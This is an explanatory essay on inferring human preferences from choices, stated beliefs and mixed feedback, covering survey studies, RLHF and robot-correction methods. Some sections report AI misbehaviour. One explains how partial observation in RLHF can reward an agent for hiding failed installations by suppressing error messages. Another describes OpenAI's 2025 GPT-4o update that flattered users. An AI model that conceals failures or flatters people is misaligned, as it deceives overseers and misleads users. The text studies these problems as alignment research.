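The last row shows that a large error in belief can have little effect on a choice. Perhaps women already thought implants were so much safer than using nothing that learning the correct figure would make little difference.

To test the model, the researchers told some of the women that 17 out of 20 women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Among those who had thought their own risk was below 85%, the average estimate rose by 23.5 percentage points, and the share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. The model predicted that such a change in beliefs would raise actual use by 4.8 points.

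This is good evidence that beliefs about risk affect these decisions, although people don't always do what they intend. A statistical check of the group found no sign that the women were trying to please the interviewer. Women whose estimates started above 85% lowered them without becoming less likely to intend to use contraception. The model would predict a drop in intention, but probably a small one, because their estimates were already close to the official figure.

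Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, review many such studies and report that measuring beliefs, instead of assuming that everyone holds the same accurate ones, changed Delavande's estimates. In another study they describe, it reversed a policy recommendation. An American school district assigned places by a system that rewarded parents for applying strategically, but many parents misjudged their children's chances of admission. Using the parents' reported beliefs, the researchers found that families would be better off under a system in which parents could simply list schools in order of preference. They would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed that parents knew the odds, because they would have taken a long-shot application as a sign that the parents badly wanted the school, when the parents may just have thought their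 chances were good.

### How far to trust the numbers

A choice fixes only the product of probability and value, so any error in a reported probability affects the inferred value. According to Manski, people tend to round to the nearest 5%, except near 0% and 100%. Rounding matters most for rare outcomes. If someone acts on a 2% risk but reports 5%, an observer will infer that the outcome matters only 40% as much to her as it does. Rounding doesn't explain the Mozambican women's beliefs about implants, though, since they could have answered with no beans or one bean but chose five on average.

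Answers also tend to cluster at 0%, 50% and 100%. Someone who says 50% may mean an even chance or may have no idea. Manski suggests letting people give a range, so that a person with no idea can say "0 to 100 percent" and a person who still says 50% probably means it. In Mozambique, only five women gave all their answers in multiples of five beans, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. More fundamentally, people may not have a probability in mind until someone asks for one. Manski accepts that a person who can state a probability doesn't necessarily use it to decide. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* discusses work that questions whether people have well-defined probabilities at all.

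People may also adjust their beliefs to justify choices they have already made. A woman who uses injections may come to believe that her partner approves of them. The model would then overestimate how much his approval influenced her choice. The average beliefs that Miller and colleagues report give some indication of how serious this problem is.

| Method | Chance of partner's approval: its users / women using nothing | Chance of pregnancy with it: its users / women using nothing |
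|---|---|---|
| Injections | 70% / 49% | 18% / 20% |
| Pill | 70% / 52% | 32% / 35% |
| Implants | 65% / 49% | 23% / 25% |
| Condoms | 72% / 53% | 22% / 15% |

The approval figures are consistent with women justifying their choices afterwards, but also with women choosing methods their partners like. The pregnancy figures make widespread justification less likely. Women who wanted to feel good about their method would presumably rate it as much safer than other women do, but users of the first three methods rate theirs as only slightly safer, and condom users rate condoms as less safe. The response to the risk information also suggests that beliefs affect choices, not only the other way round. Partners' approval had the largest predicted effect, but the evidence on it included no such test.

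### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who judge a machine's work often have to guess what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens to RLHF in this situation. Their evaluator compares two records of an agent's behaviour, such as two computer logs. She considers which trajectories could have produced each record o and estimates its value as

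V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where B(s | o) is the probability she gives to trajectory s after seeing the record, and G(s) is the trajectory's total reward. She then chooses between the records by the Boltzmann formula, with V in place of reward. In the terms of Jeon and colleagues, her belief is the grounding. A standard RLHF program assumes that she saw everything, so it treats V(o) as the reward of what actually happened.

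In one example from the paper, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can now try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Compared with stopping after Python, success is worth 5 and failure −1. The ordinary command reports only errors, so a log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. Another command prints a long report, which the evaluator finds annoying. The paper leaves some of the numbers open, so the table assumes that attempts succeed 80% of the time and that the long report reduces the value of a success by 2. It compares each policy's average value with how good the policy looks to two evaluators, who believe that a log with no mention of NumPy means success 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

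| What the agent does | True value | How it looks at 80% | How it looks at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the ordinary command | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Uses the command with the long report | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The ordinary command is the best policy, but neither evaluator's feedback leads the agent to it. The optimistic evaluator rewards the agent for doing nothing, because she takes a silent log as a sign of probable success, whereas an attempt might produce an error. The sceptical evaluator rewards the long report, even though she would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*.

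They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong if each state always produces the same observation and the program has unlimited comparisons. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. If the policy that looks best is worse than the truly best one, its gap must be larger, so it must make her overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive her, because training reinforces whatever she prefers.

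A second example shows how this rewards active concealment. The agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the card, with or without suppressing error messages. Compared with stopping after the drivers, a visible failure is worth −5. Suppose that a hidden failure is worth −10, because nobody knows to fix it. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. If the evaluator sees this log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, she values the log at −2. With β at 1, she prefers it 95% of the time to a log with an error message. Successful installations look the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her feedback favours suppressing them.

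With these numbers, concealment no longer looks better once her suspicion exceeds 50%. But greater suspicion also counts against an agent that simply stopped. If the installation is so likely to fail that stopping is best, her feedback can push the agent to attempt it anyway, just to leave a clear record.

### What remains unknown once beliefs are modelled

A program that knows what the evaluator believes can interpret her feedback better. It can infer V(o) for every record, up to a constant, from her comparisons, and then look for trajectory rewards that would produce these values. Some changes to those rewards don't affect V because they cancel out in the average for every record. The program can reject many of these changes because a trajectory's reward must be the sum of its states' rewards. Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from the constant, the only remaining ambiguity is the set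 of changes that cancel out for every record and also come from some assignment of rewards to states. In their notation this is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** turns trajectory rewards into the evaluator's values and **Γ** turns state rewards into trajectory rewards.

In the NumPy example, no ambiguity remains. The silent log reveals only an average of two trajectories, quiet success and not trying, but other logs reveal what not trying is worth. Suppose that the evaluator's comparisons give these values:

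- an agent that does nothing at all: 0;
- an agent that fails to install NumPy and then stops: −1;
- an agent that installs Python, fails to install NumPy and then stops: 1.

The first two trajectories show that a failed step is worth 1 less than an idle one. Replacing the failed step in the third trajectory with an idle one therefore gives a value of 2 for installing Python and then stopping. If she values the silent log at 6 and thinks it means success 80% of the time, then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (value of success) = 6, so quiet success is worth 7, which is 5 more than stopping, as it should be.

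In the CUDA example, the evaluator's feedback still leaves her preferences ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and no other log helps to separate the two cases. Suppose that when she sees a success, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent suppressed errors. Raising the reward for success with suppression by 9 and lowering the reward for ordinary success by 1 leaves the average reward she expects unchanged, since 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The program could therefore infer that she strongly prefers installations with suppressed errors, and suppress errors for that reason. More comparisons of the same logs would not correct this mistake, but showing her the commands as well would, because she could then tell the two kinds of success apart.

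The program also has to get her beliefs right. If there is no ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. How much a given error matters depends on the situation. Suppose the NumPy evaluator thinks a silent log means success 80% of the time, but the program assumes 70%. If success is truly worth 5 more than stopping, the program will infer about 5.7. If she thinks a silent log means success only 10% of the time and the program assumes 5%, it will infer 10, twice the true difference. A wrong probability changes the inferred value because, as with Ana's fruit, the log determines only the product of the two.

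### Belief models that need not be exact

Lang and colleagues leave open how to find out what an evaluator believes. For the silent log, a researcher could ask her for a single probability, as Miller and colleagues did with beans. But a long computer session has too many possible histories to ask about each one, and she is unlikely to have a probability for each. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes her belief as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each is present. Her feedback is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes the feature.

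In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. If a program takes into account that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, it can attribute their approval to grasping instead of to holding the hand in front of the ball.

The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across the videos. Suppose she gives 3 to a video in which she thinks the hand grasped the ball, and 1 to a video in which she thinks it grasped the ball and bumped the table. A bump must then be worth −2, even if she never saw one alone. In general, the program can calculate the value of any combination of features that it can build by adding and subtracting combinations she believed she saw.

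Lang and Forré show that the model does not need her exact list of features, which nobody has. A different list works if it *covers* hers, meaning that the model can represent every combination of true rewards and feedback that her own model allows. For example, a model with no feature for "grasped" could calculate how far she thinks the hand grasped the ball from the features "the fingers touch the ball" and "the ball moves with the hand". If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, it can replace the exact one. A longer list is more likely to cover hers, but it leaves more values to infer and so may need more varied feedback.

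Lang and Forré suggest building such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this. The features would also have to reflect what the evaluator believes is happening. If the camera angle makes her think the fingers touch the ball when they don't, the model must represent that false belief. Liu and colleagues found that language models expect people to be more rational than they really are, so a model might wrongly assume that she noticed the gap between the fingers and the ball.

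## Combining several kinds of evidence in one estimate

Ana's friend can now use ten years of Ana's lunches, her answers on the phone and, if he asks, her opinion of the canteen's fruit. Each is a *channel*, meaning one kind of evidence about what she wants. To combine them, he needs a rule for how much each should change his mind.

Jeon and colleagues simply multiply. If c₁ to cₙ are things that a person did or said, in any mixture of channels, then

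P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P₁(c₁ | r) × P₂(c₂ | r) × … × Pₙ(cₙ | r).

Each factor is the Boltzmann formula for one piece of evidence, with its own choice set, grounding and β. The observer updates his beliefs with this joint likelihood just as he would after a single answer.

Suppose the friend starts with equal probabilities for the three accounts of Ana. Her lunches don't help him choose between them, because all three give cake the same probability, 88%. He phones her and asks whether she would rather have cake or fresh fruit, and she says fruit. Then she adds that she had thought the canteen's fruit was spoiled.

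| | H1: wants cake | H2: gives in to temptation | H3: thinks the fruit is spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the call | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chance that she says "fruit" | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Probability after that answer | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Chance that she mentions spoiled fruit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability after both | 0.013 | 0.099 | 0.888 |

The chances of 0.1 and 0.9 are assumptions about how reliably she reports her beliefs. The friend could have stopped after the first answer, since fresh fruit is the right dessert under both H2 and H3, which together already had a probability of 94%. The canteen's cook needs the second answer as well. If H3 is true, fruit that is visibly fresh would change what Ana eats, but if H2 is true, the cook would do better to move the cake away from the counter. (All of this assumes that one of the three accounts is right,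 and a fourth could undo it.)

### What the product assumes

Multiplying the factors assumes that all the evidence comes from a single reward function. If Ana wants different things at noon and in the evening, no single function describes her, and the combined estimate will be a compromise between the two.

It also assumes that her errors in different channels are independent given her reward function. Suppose she pushes the robot's arm down and says "carry it lower", and each alone would multiply the odds that she wants cups carried low by 7.4. If the errors are independent, the two together multiply the odds by about 55. But she may think the cup is full when it is empty, and not care how high the robot carries empty cups. In that case, one mistaken belief produced both the push and the remark, so the remark adds no evidence beyond the push. In Ana's dessert calculation, each account includes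 her temptations and beliefs as well as her reward function, so the errors need to be independent only given all three.

If every β is very large, the product eliminates all reward functions except those consistent with every piece of evidence, which form the feasible set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that must balance efficient movement against its distance from a person and from a table. They start with 1,371 combinations of weights on these three considerations.

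A robot's designer first writes a reward function that works well in two training scenes. Many combinations of weights fit it, but they lead to very different movements in two new scenes. The robot then shows the designer an inefficient path close to the table. She improves the path, which rules out combinations that sacrifice efficiency to stay near the table. Finally, she compares two paths, and every remaining combination produces the right movement in all four scenes. All the feedback followed without mistakes from one known set of weights, so the example shows that, under ideal conditions, one kind of feedback can rule out combinations that another leaves open.

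### A push and a remark together

When Ana pushed the arm down, she also pulled it towards herself, and a robot that learned from the push alone began to carry hot coffee close to her body. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a push with whatever the person says at the same time.

The estimate uses the push as Bajcsy and colleagues did, through ΔΦ, the amount by which the push changed each feature of the path. To interpret the remark, the language model GPT-4o first produces an *attention mask*, which assigns 1 to each feature the remark concerns and 0 to the rest. It then suggests a shift μ in each feature's weight, along with a confidence m between 0 and 1.

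Nobody can write down the probability of every sentence that Ana might have said. The researchers therefore treat μ as a noisy measurement of the gap between the robot's current weight and the weight she really has in mind. The variance of the noise is

σ² = k² × (1 − m)² / m²,

where k is a constant (they also add a tiny number to m to avoid dividing by zero). High confidence means little noise. The mask goes into the prior. A feature marked 1 gets a prior variance v of about 1, so its weight can move freely, while a feature marked 0 gets a variance of about a millionth and stays almost where it was.

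If d is the change in one feature's weight, the most probable value of d is the one that maximises

d × ΔΦ − d² / (2v) − (μ − d)² / (2σ²).

The three terms come from the push, the prior and the remark. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update in closed form, so the robot doesn't have to search for it:

d = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (σ² / v + 1).

For a feature marked 1, this is a weighted average of ΔΦ, the change the push alone would have made, and μ, the change the language model estimates from the remark. When k is 1, μ gets 99% of the weight if the model's confidence is 0.9, 50% if it is 0.5 and 6% if it is 0.2.

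The table applies this to Ana's push, with both weights starting at 0. The shifts and confidences are illustrative.

| | Height | Distance from Ana |
|---|---|---|
| New weights from the push alone | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Reading of "Carry it lower" | Shift −1, confidence 0.9 | Masked |
| New weights | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reading of "Careful!" | Shift −0.5, confidence 0.2 | Shift +0.5, confidence 0.2 |
| New weights | −0.41 | −0.16 |

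The instruction "Carry it lower" removes the unwanted preference for carrying coffee close to her. Losey and colleagues achieved the same result by updating only the feature that had changed most, whereas here the robot uses her words to identify which feature to update. "Careful!" helps very little. The language model correctly guesses that she would like the hot cup further away, but with so little confidence that the robot relies mostly on the push and repeats its mistake.

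To keep the weights stable, the program caps each suggested shift at five times the size of ΔΦ, so a remark can't change the weight of a feature that the push left unchanged. If Ana pushes the arm straight down without changing its distance to her laptop and says "and keep away from my laptop", the robot learns nothing about the laptop. GPT-4o also receives ΔΦ when it interprets the remark. This helps it identify what "that thing" refers to, but its suggested shift then already reflects the push. The formula treats that shift as separate evidence and so counts the push twice.

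### From simulated drivers to real ones

Abi Nader and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car whose driver cared a lot about avoiding traffic cones and other cars but only a little about avoiding puddles. The driver steered away from cones while making remarks that ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The table shows the error in the learned weights after four interventions, measured as the average squared difference between the normalised learned and true weights, so 0 is perfect.

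| Scene | Push alone | Push and mask | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes with a car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four lanes with several cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

According to the paper's summary, error fell by over 70% compared with methods such as learning from the push alone. That is right for the two simple scenes, but the reductions with other cars on the road were 23% and 35%. Clear remarks helped more than vague ones. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone", 0.28 with "Be careful", and 0.51 with the push alone.

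Another version, which used only the language model's suggestion and left ΔΦ out of the formula, did about as well as the full method, with an error of 0.202 against 0.206 in the four-lane scene. In a similar test with a robot arm, the errors were 0.043 and 0.044, while using the push alone gave an error of 0.102. But the language model was still told how the push had changed each feature. When the researchers withheld this information, the model misinterpreted vague remarks and the error rose considerably. The simulations therefore show that a language model needs information about what the person did to interpret what she said, but they don't show any benefit from the formula that combines the two.

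Twelve expert users then corrected a simulated arm with a 3D mouse while explaining their corrections aloud. Both versions again did better than the push alone, and their errors were similar.

The result changed when 15 non-experts used a steering wheel to correct the car. The full method had significantly lower error than either the language-only version (p = 0.015) or learning from the push alone (p = 0.040), and participants ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than learning from the push alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

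The researchers attribute the difference to how people talk. The simulated driver's remarks corresponded directly to the robot's features, but real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which did not. In such cases the language model's confidence falls and the push gets more weight. The words also made up for bad steering. One participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and the combined update avoided the wrong inference that would have followed from the steering alone.

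This is reasonable evidence that combining the channels helps with ordinary users, but the study was small. Each participant tried each of the three methods on a different road, and the simulations suggest that the road greatly affects the error. The researchers balanced the pairings of method and road across participants, which only partly solves this problem. They had also shown everyone the correct driving beforehand, so participants weren't expressing their own preferences. Going from speech to new weights took roughly three to six seconds, which is a long time in a moving car.

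### How much weight each channel gets

In QuickLAP, the language model's confidence determines how much weight the words get. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, β sets the weight. Taking logarithms turns the formula's product into a sum, so each answer adds evidence for one side or the other. If the friend is deciding whether Ana prefers fruit to cake by 2 or cake to fruit by 2, each answer moves the log-odds by 2β. An answer multiplies the odds by 7.4 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 5. If he assumes a β of 5 for a channel in which she actually answers with a β of 1, one mistaken answer in that channel will cancel five correct answers from a channel to which he assigns a β of 1.

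Researchers have often set β to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measure it instead in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They give people a known reward function to pursue, collect their feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. They do this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person chooses when to halt a robot. In simulations on small grids, a β fitted to 20 pieces of feedback worked almost as well as the true value, and much better than 1 when the simulated person was very unreliable.

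Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with three short proofs. If a person never errs, the true reward function is among those that fit her choices best, whatever β the observer assumes. But as the assumed β rises, the observer concentrates his belief on fewer reward functions. And if she makes a mistake, the probability of her choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if Ana values fruit 2 units more than cake but says "cake" by mistake, the probability of that answer is 12% at a β of 1 and about 0.005% at a β of 5. An observer who assumes a β of 5 will therefore nearly rule out her true reward function. The researchers recommend choosing a low β when unsure.

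People's mistakes may not follow the Boltzmann formula at all, so the researchers also simulated three biases. Fitting β improved the results for simulated people who were short-sighted or who noticed only the most intense moments of an experience, but not for those who were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where fitting β helped, a program given the exact bias often did much better. Lowering β makes the observer less confident in biased feedback but doesn't reveal the direction of the bias.

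The researchers then tested the idea on seven people, who gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Fitting β improved what the program learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

This kind of calibration requires people to pursue a goal that researchers assign, so it doesn't work for Ana's own dessert preferences. Combining channels can partly replace it. If she chooses fruit over cake 88% of the time in one channel and 73% in another, the log-odds are about 2 and 1. Since the difference in reward is the same in both, β must be twice as large in the first channel. Economists use this reasoning when they pool survey answers with purchases. The method gives only the ratio of the two βs, and it fails if either channel has its own bias.

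### Choosing what to ask next

An observer who can use several channels also has to decide which to use next. Jeon and colleagues suggest picking the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the average of

log [P(answer | r) / P(answer)]

over the reward functions he considers possible and the answers each would lead to. This is high when different reward functions predict different answers.

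Choosing the question with the highest expected information gain can be worse than choosing the one that most improves the decision. Before the call, asking Ana whether she would rather have cake or fresh fruit has an expected gain of 0.43 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Asking whether she thinks the canteen's fruit is spoiled has an expected gain of 0.48 bits, so under the first rule her friend would ask about spoilage. But her answer could not change which dessert he brings. If she says yes, H3 is very likely and he should bring fresh fruit. If she says no, H1 has a probability of 47%, so fruit is still the better choice. He would be right two times out of three, the same as without asking, whereas asking about her preference would make him right 88% of the time.

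Jeon and colleagues extended their program for choosing pairs of paths so that it could also request demonstrations. It again picked whichever question would leave the fewest candidates. They reserved four of their eight grids for the final test. The program did best by requesting demonstrations first and comparisons later. A demonstration is very informative at the start because the person has picked one path out of all the possible ones, but further demonstrations soon add little. Comparisons then help with fine distinctions, because the program can choose two paths that differ in exactly the respect that is still uncertain.

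This experiment assumed that people never make mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that the order can reverse when they do. Comparisons become more informative than demonstrations once β is low, even if β is the same for both channels. A person who chooses almost at random among all possible paths will probably pick one that reveals nothing about her goal, but the program can leave such paths out of a comparison.

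The program therefore needs a good estimate of β both to choose its questions and to interpret the answers. In one simulation, people were very unreliable at demonstrations (β of 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (β of 10). A program that assumed a β of 1 for both chose its questions badly, partly because it underestimated how reliable the comparisons were. So guessing low is safer when interpreting an answer than when deciding what to ask. In the study with seven people, fitting β helped especially when the program could choose between the two kinds of question.

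### What the choice of channel reveals

Sometimes the person picks the channel. When Ana switched the robot's arm off, the press showed only that stopping seemed better to her than continuing. But if she could also have pushed the arm, her decision not to do so is further evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this a *meta-choice*, and they model it with another Boltzmann formula:

P(channel i | r) ∝ exp(β₀ × average reward of what she would achieve through channel i).

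Here β₀ measures how well she picks channels. Suppose that continuing is worth −2 to her and stopping is worth 0. A push would fix the cup's height, making the rest of the motion worth 2, but it would not fix a noisy motor, so the rest would still be worth −2. With only an off switch and a β of 1, she would press it 88% of the time in either case, so a press would not help identify the trouble. If she can choose between the switch and a push, and β₀ is 1, she picks the switch 12% of the time when the trouble is height and 88% of the time when it is noise. A press then multiplies the odds that the trouble is noise by 7.4.

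Multiplying the likelihoods of each piece of feedback is suitable when the observer decides which kind of feedback to request. When the person chooses the kind herself, the options she passed over also affect what her feedback means, and the simple product misses this evidence.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated person who could correct a robot or switch it off as it crossed a grid containing lava. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so the person's best choice was to switch the robot off. A program that considered what else the person could have done became more certain that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was best, and the same program learned more about how much the person wanted the robot to reach its goal, because she hadn't switched it off.

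The gain depends on the person picking channels sensibly. A program that assumed the simulated person had a reason for her choice reached badly wrong conclusions when she picked at random. If she picked with some care, it did little harm for the program to misjudge how much. The researchers conclude that it is safer to ignore the choice of channel when people are poor at making it. Ana, for example, may press the switch only because it is nearer than the arm. A more complete model would include the effort each option takes, as the models of silence did.

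### Learning from many kinds of feedback at once

The methods so far involve two or three kinds of evidence and a few weights. Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback on tasks such as making a jointed figure run: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gives a score to a cluster of similar situations and actions instead of to one stretch of behaviour.

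Agents that learned from descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations worked better for a swimming task. When the researchers added errors, reward functions learned from descriptions lost little accuracy, while those learned from ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate. However, a program produced the descriptions by averaging the true rewards in up to 10,000 clusters of body positions and movements. People could hardly do this, so the result is better evidence of the value of such information than of the best way to collect it.

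Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by training a separate reward function on each and averaging their outputs. In a second version, they gave less weight to functions whose outputs were more uncertain in a given situation. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse.

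The difference between averaging reward functions and multiplying likelihoods may explain some of this. Suppose a set of demonstrations contains no information about whether Ana minds noise. In the product, the demonstrations multiply the probability of every candidate view about noise by the same number, so they don't affect that question. A reward function trained only on those demonstrations must still give noisy motions some score, and the average includes that arbitrary score. Weighting by uncertainty should reduce the problem, but only if each function's uncertainty is accurate, and the researchers suspect that theirs may not have been.

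A single reward function trained on everything avoids averaging, but then demonstrations pose a practical difficulty. In Jeon and colleagues' model, a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, and for a complex task nobody can add up the formula's denominator over all of them. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, replace this choice with a ranking of trajectories that the program has actually seen. Good demonstrations rank above the agent's own attempts, and its attempts rank above demonstrations of what not to do. Each item then counts as a choice from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it:

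P(item) = exp(β × R(item)) / [exp(β × R(item)) + Σ exp(β × R(lower item))].

Suppose that a good demonstration, the agent's attempt and a bad demonstration have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that β is 1. The good demonstration comes first with probability 67%, and the attempt beats the bad demonstration with probability 73%, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 49%. An ordinary comparison is a ranking of two items, and the program multiplies its probability in with the rest. Brown and colleagues also show that the learned rewards agree with every ranking if the negative logarithm of the full product is below log 2, because each factor must then exceed one half. That happens only if each item has a higher reward than every item ranked below it.

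Researchers had usually trained on demonstrations first and then adjusted the result with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found that a similar order worked best for asking questions, but a program need not learn from the answers in the order it collects them. A program that trains in stages may forget in the second stage what it learned in the first. In tests with simulated feedback, Brown and colleagues' method clearly outperformed training in stages when feedback was scarce, and mixing several kinds of feedback was often better than using one. The method assumes that good demonstrations are better than anything the agent will do, so if the agent outperforms the demonstrations, the ranking will penalize it for doing so.

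### When an extra channel makes things worse

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025), the company's training combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

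The thumbs data were only one of several changes, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. Still, the account suggests a plausible way for extra evidence to make an estimate worse. Suppose that reviewers prefer an honest answer to a flattering one 73% of the time, that users favour the flattering one in 73% of their thumbs ratings, and that there are ten thumbs ratings for every reviewer judgement. The honest answer then wins only 31% of the time overall. An observer who assumes that both groups express the same reward function with independent errors will conclude that the flattering answer's reward is higher by about 0.8, with β at 1. More thumbs ratings will make the observer more certain of this, because users' errors consistently favour flattery and so do not cancel out.

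Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and a trial suggested that users liked the new version. But the trial was not independent confirmation of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, since both measured what users liked at the time.

An observer could allow for this by adding a term to the model for how much flattery affects users' thumbs ratings. In the example, this effect is 2, the difference between log-odds of 1 among reviewers and −1 among users. This calculation depends on his decision to trust the reviewers. If he trusted the users instead, he would conclude from the same data that the reviewers have a bias of 2 towards bluntness.

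## When people say one thing and choose another

In the ChatGPT example, two groups disagreed, and the observer had to decide which to trust. He faces the same decision when one person's words and actions disagree. Suppose Ana tells her friend that she prefers fruit, then takes cake at the counter. Her statement is a *stated preference*, which a person reports in words or in a hypothetical choice, and it conflicts with the preference her action reveals. For much of the twentieth century, most economists would have told the friend to trust Ana's action over her words.

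### Why economists came to trust choices

Economists once explained purchases by the satisfaction that goods gave people, which nobody could measure. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed a theory that didn't rely on satisfaction. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson assumed only that she is consistent, meaning that she won't buy the second basket on another day when she could afford the first. He and others later showed how to work out a person's ranking of baskets from enough prices and purchases. A purchase also costs the buyer money, while answering a question about preferences is usually free. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) traces economists' distrust of self-reports to this difference. Manski questioned that distrust.

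The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that a choice doesn't show why it was made. In one of his examples, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket, though she would take one if there were two. By Samuelson's standard she is inconsistent, because she chooses an apple over nothing when there are two apples but not when there is one. An observer who knows about manners sees nothing odd in this. Sen also pointed out that people sometimes do what they think is right at a cost to themselves, so their choices don't always show what is good for them. In a 1973 lecture, he argued that economists had exaggerated how hard it is to learn about people by talking to them and underestimated how hard it is to interpret what they do.

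### How large the gap is

Researchers have mostly measured this gap in money. Alfnes, Yue and Jensen describe *hypothetical bias* as people's willingness to spend more when a question has no consequences than when they have to pay. Experimenters measure it by asking people what they would pay for a good, having the same people or others actually pay for it, and comparing the two amounts.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three on average. A 2020 meta-analysis, *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, found an average overstatement of only 21%.

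The kind of good probably explains part of this difference. List and Gallet found less bias for private goods, which one person buys and uses, than for public goods such as a clean river. People often buy groceries but seldom buy a share of a river, so they have little experience to draw on when surveyed about what the river is worth to them. Averages of ratios can also mislead. If people overstate by factors of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 8.4 in four studies, the average is 3, even though they were nearly right in three of the studies.

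No single correction works everywhere. A panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended halving the amounts people say they would pay. If people say they would pay $30 for something but would really pay only $10, halving their answer gives $15, which is 50% too high. If they say $12.10 instead, halving gives $6.05, which is about 40% too low.

The way researchers ask also matters. They can ask people directly what they would pay, or infer it indirectly, for example from hypothetical choices between products at various prices. In the meta-analysis of consumer goods, the indirect method overestimated real payments by more than direct questions did, although many researchers had expected it to be more accurate.

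*External Validity of Contingent Valuation* explains that asking the same person both questions makes it less likely that a difference between her answers comes from a difference between two groups of people. But in the meta-analysis of consumer goods, the bias was larger in studies that used this design, so the design itself may affect the answers.

Some adjustments help narrow the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Little and Berrens (2004), in *Explaining Disparities between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values*, extended List and Gallet's analysis with a 29% larger data set. Such studies show that people say yes to hypothetical prices more often than to real ones, and that the difference shrinks when researchers account for how certain people are of their answers. Alfnes, Yue and Jensen propose using people's desire to give consistent answers to a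 series of questions.

Even uncorrected answers can be useful. If Ana triples every price she names, her answers still show which desserts she values most and the ratios between their values. Economists use this when they combine what people say with what they buy.

### Pooling survey answers with purchases

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed the standard method around 1990 to predict how people would travel. They assumed that the same wants lie behind people's survey answers and their real choices, but that one source may be noisier than the other. In the notation of the Boltzmann formula, with s standing for either source,

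log [P_s(A) / P_s(B)] = β_s × w · (x_A − x_B) + c_s.

Here x lists the features of each option, such as its price, and w lists how much people care about each feature. Both sources share w, but each has its own β and its own constant c for any general tendency to favour one of the options. Only the product of β and w can be estimated from the data, so the researcher sets β to 1 for purchases and estimates it for the survey. She then looks for the values that make the two datasets together most probable.

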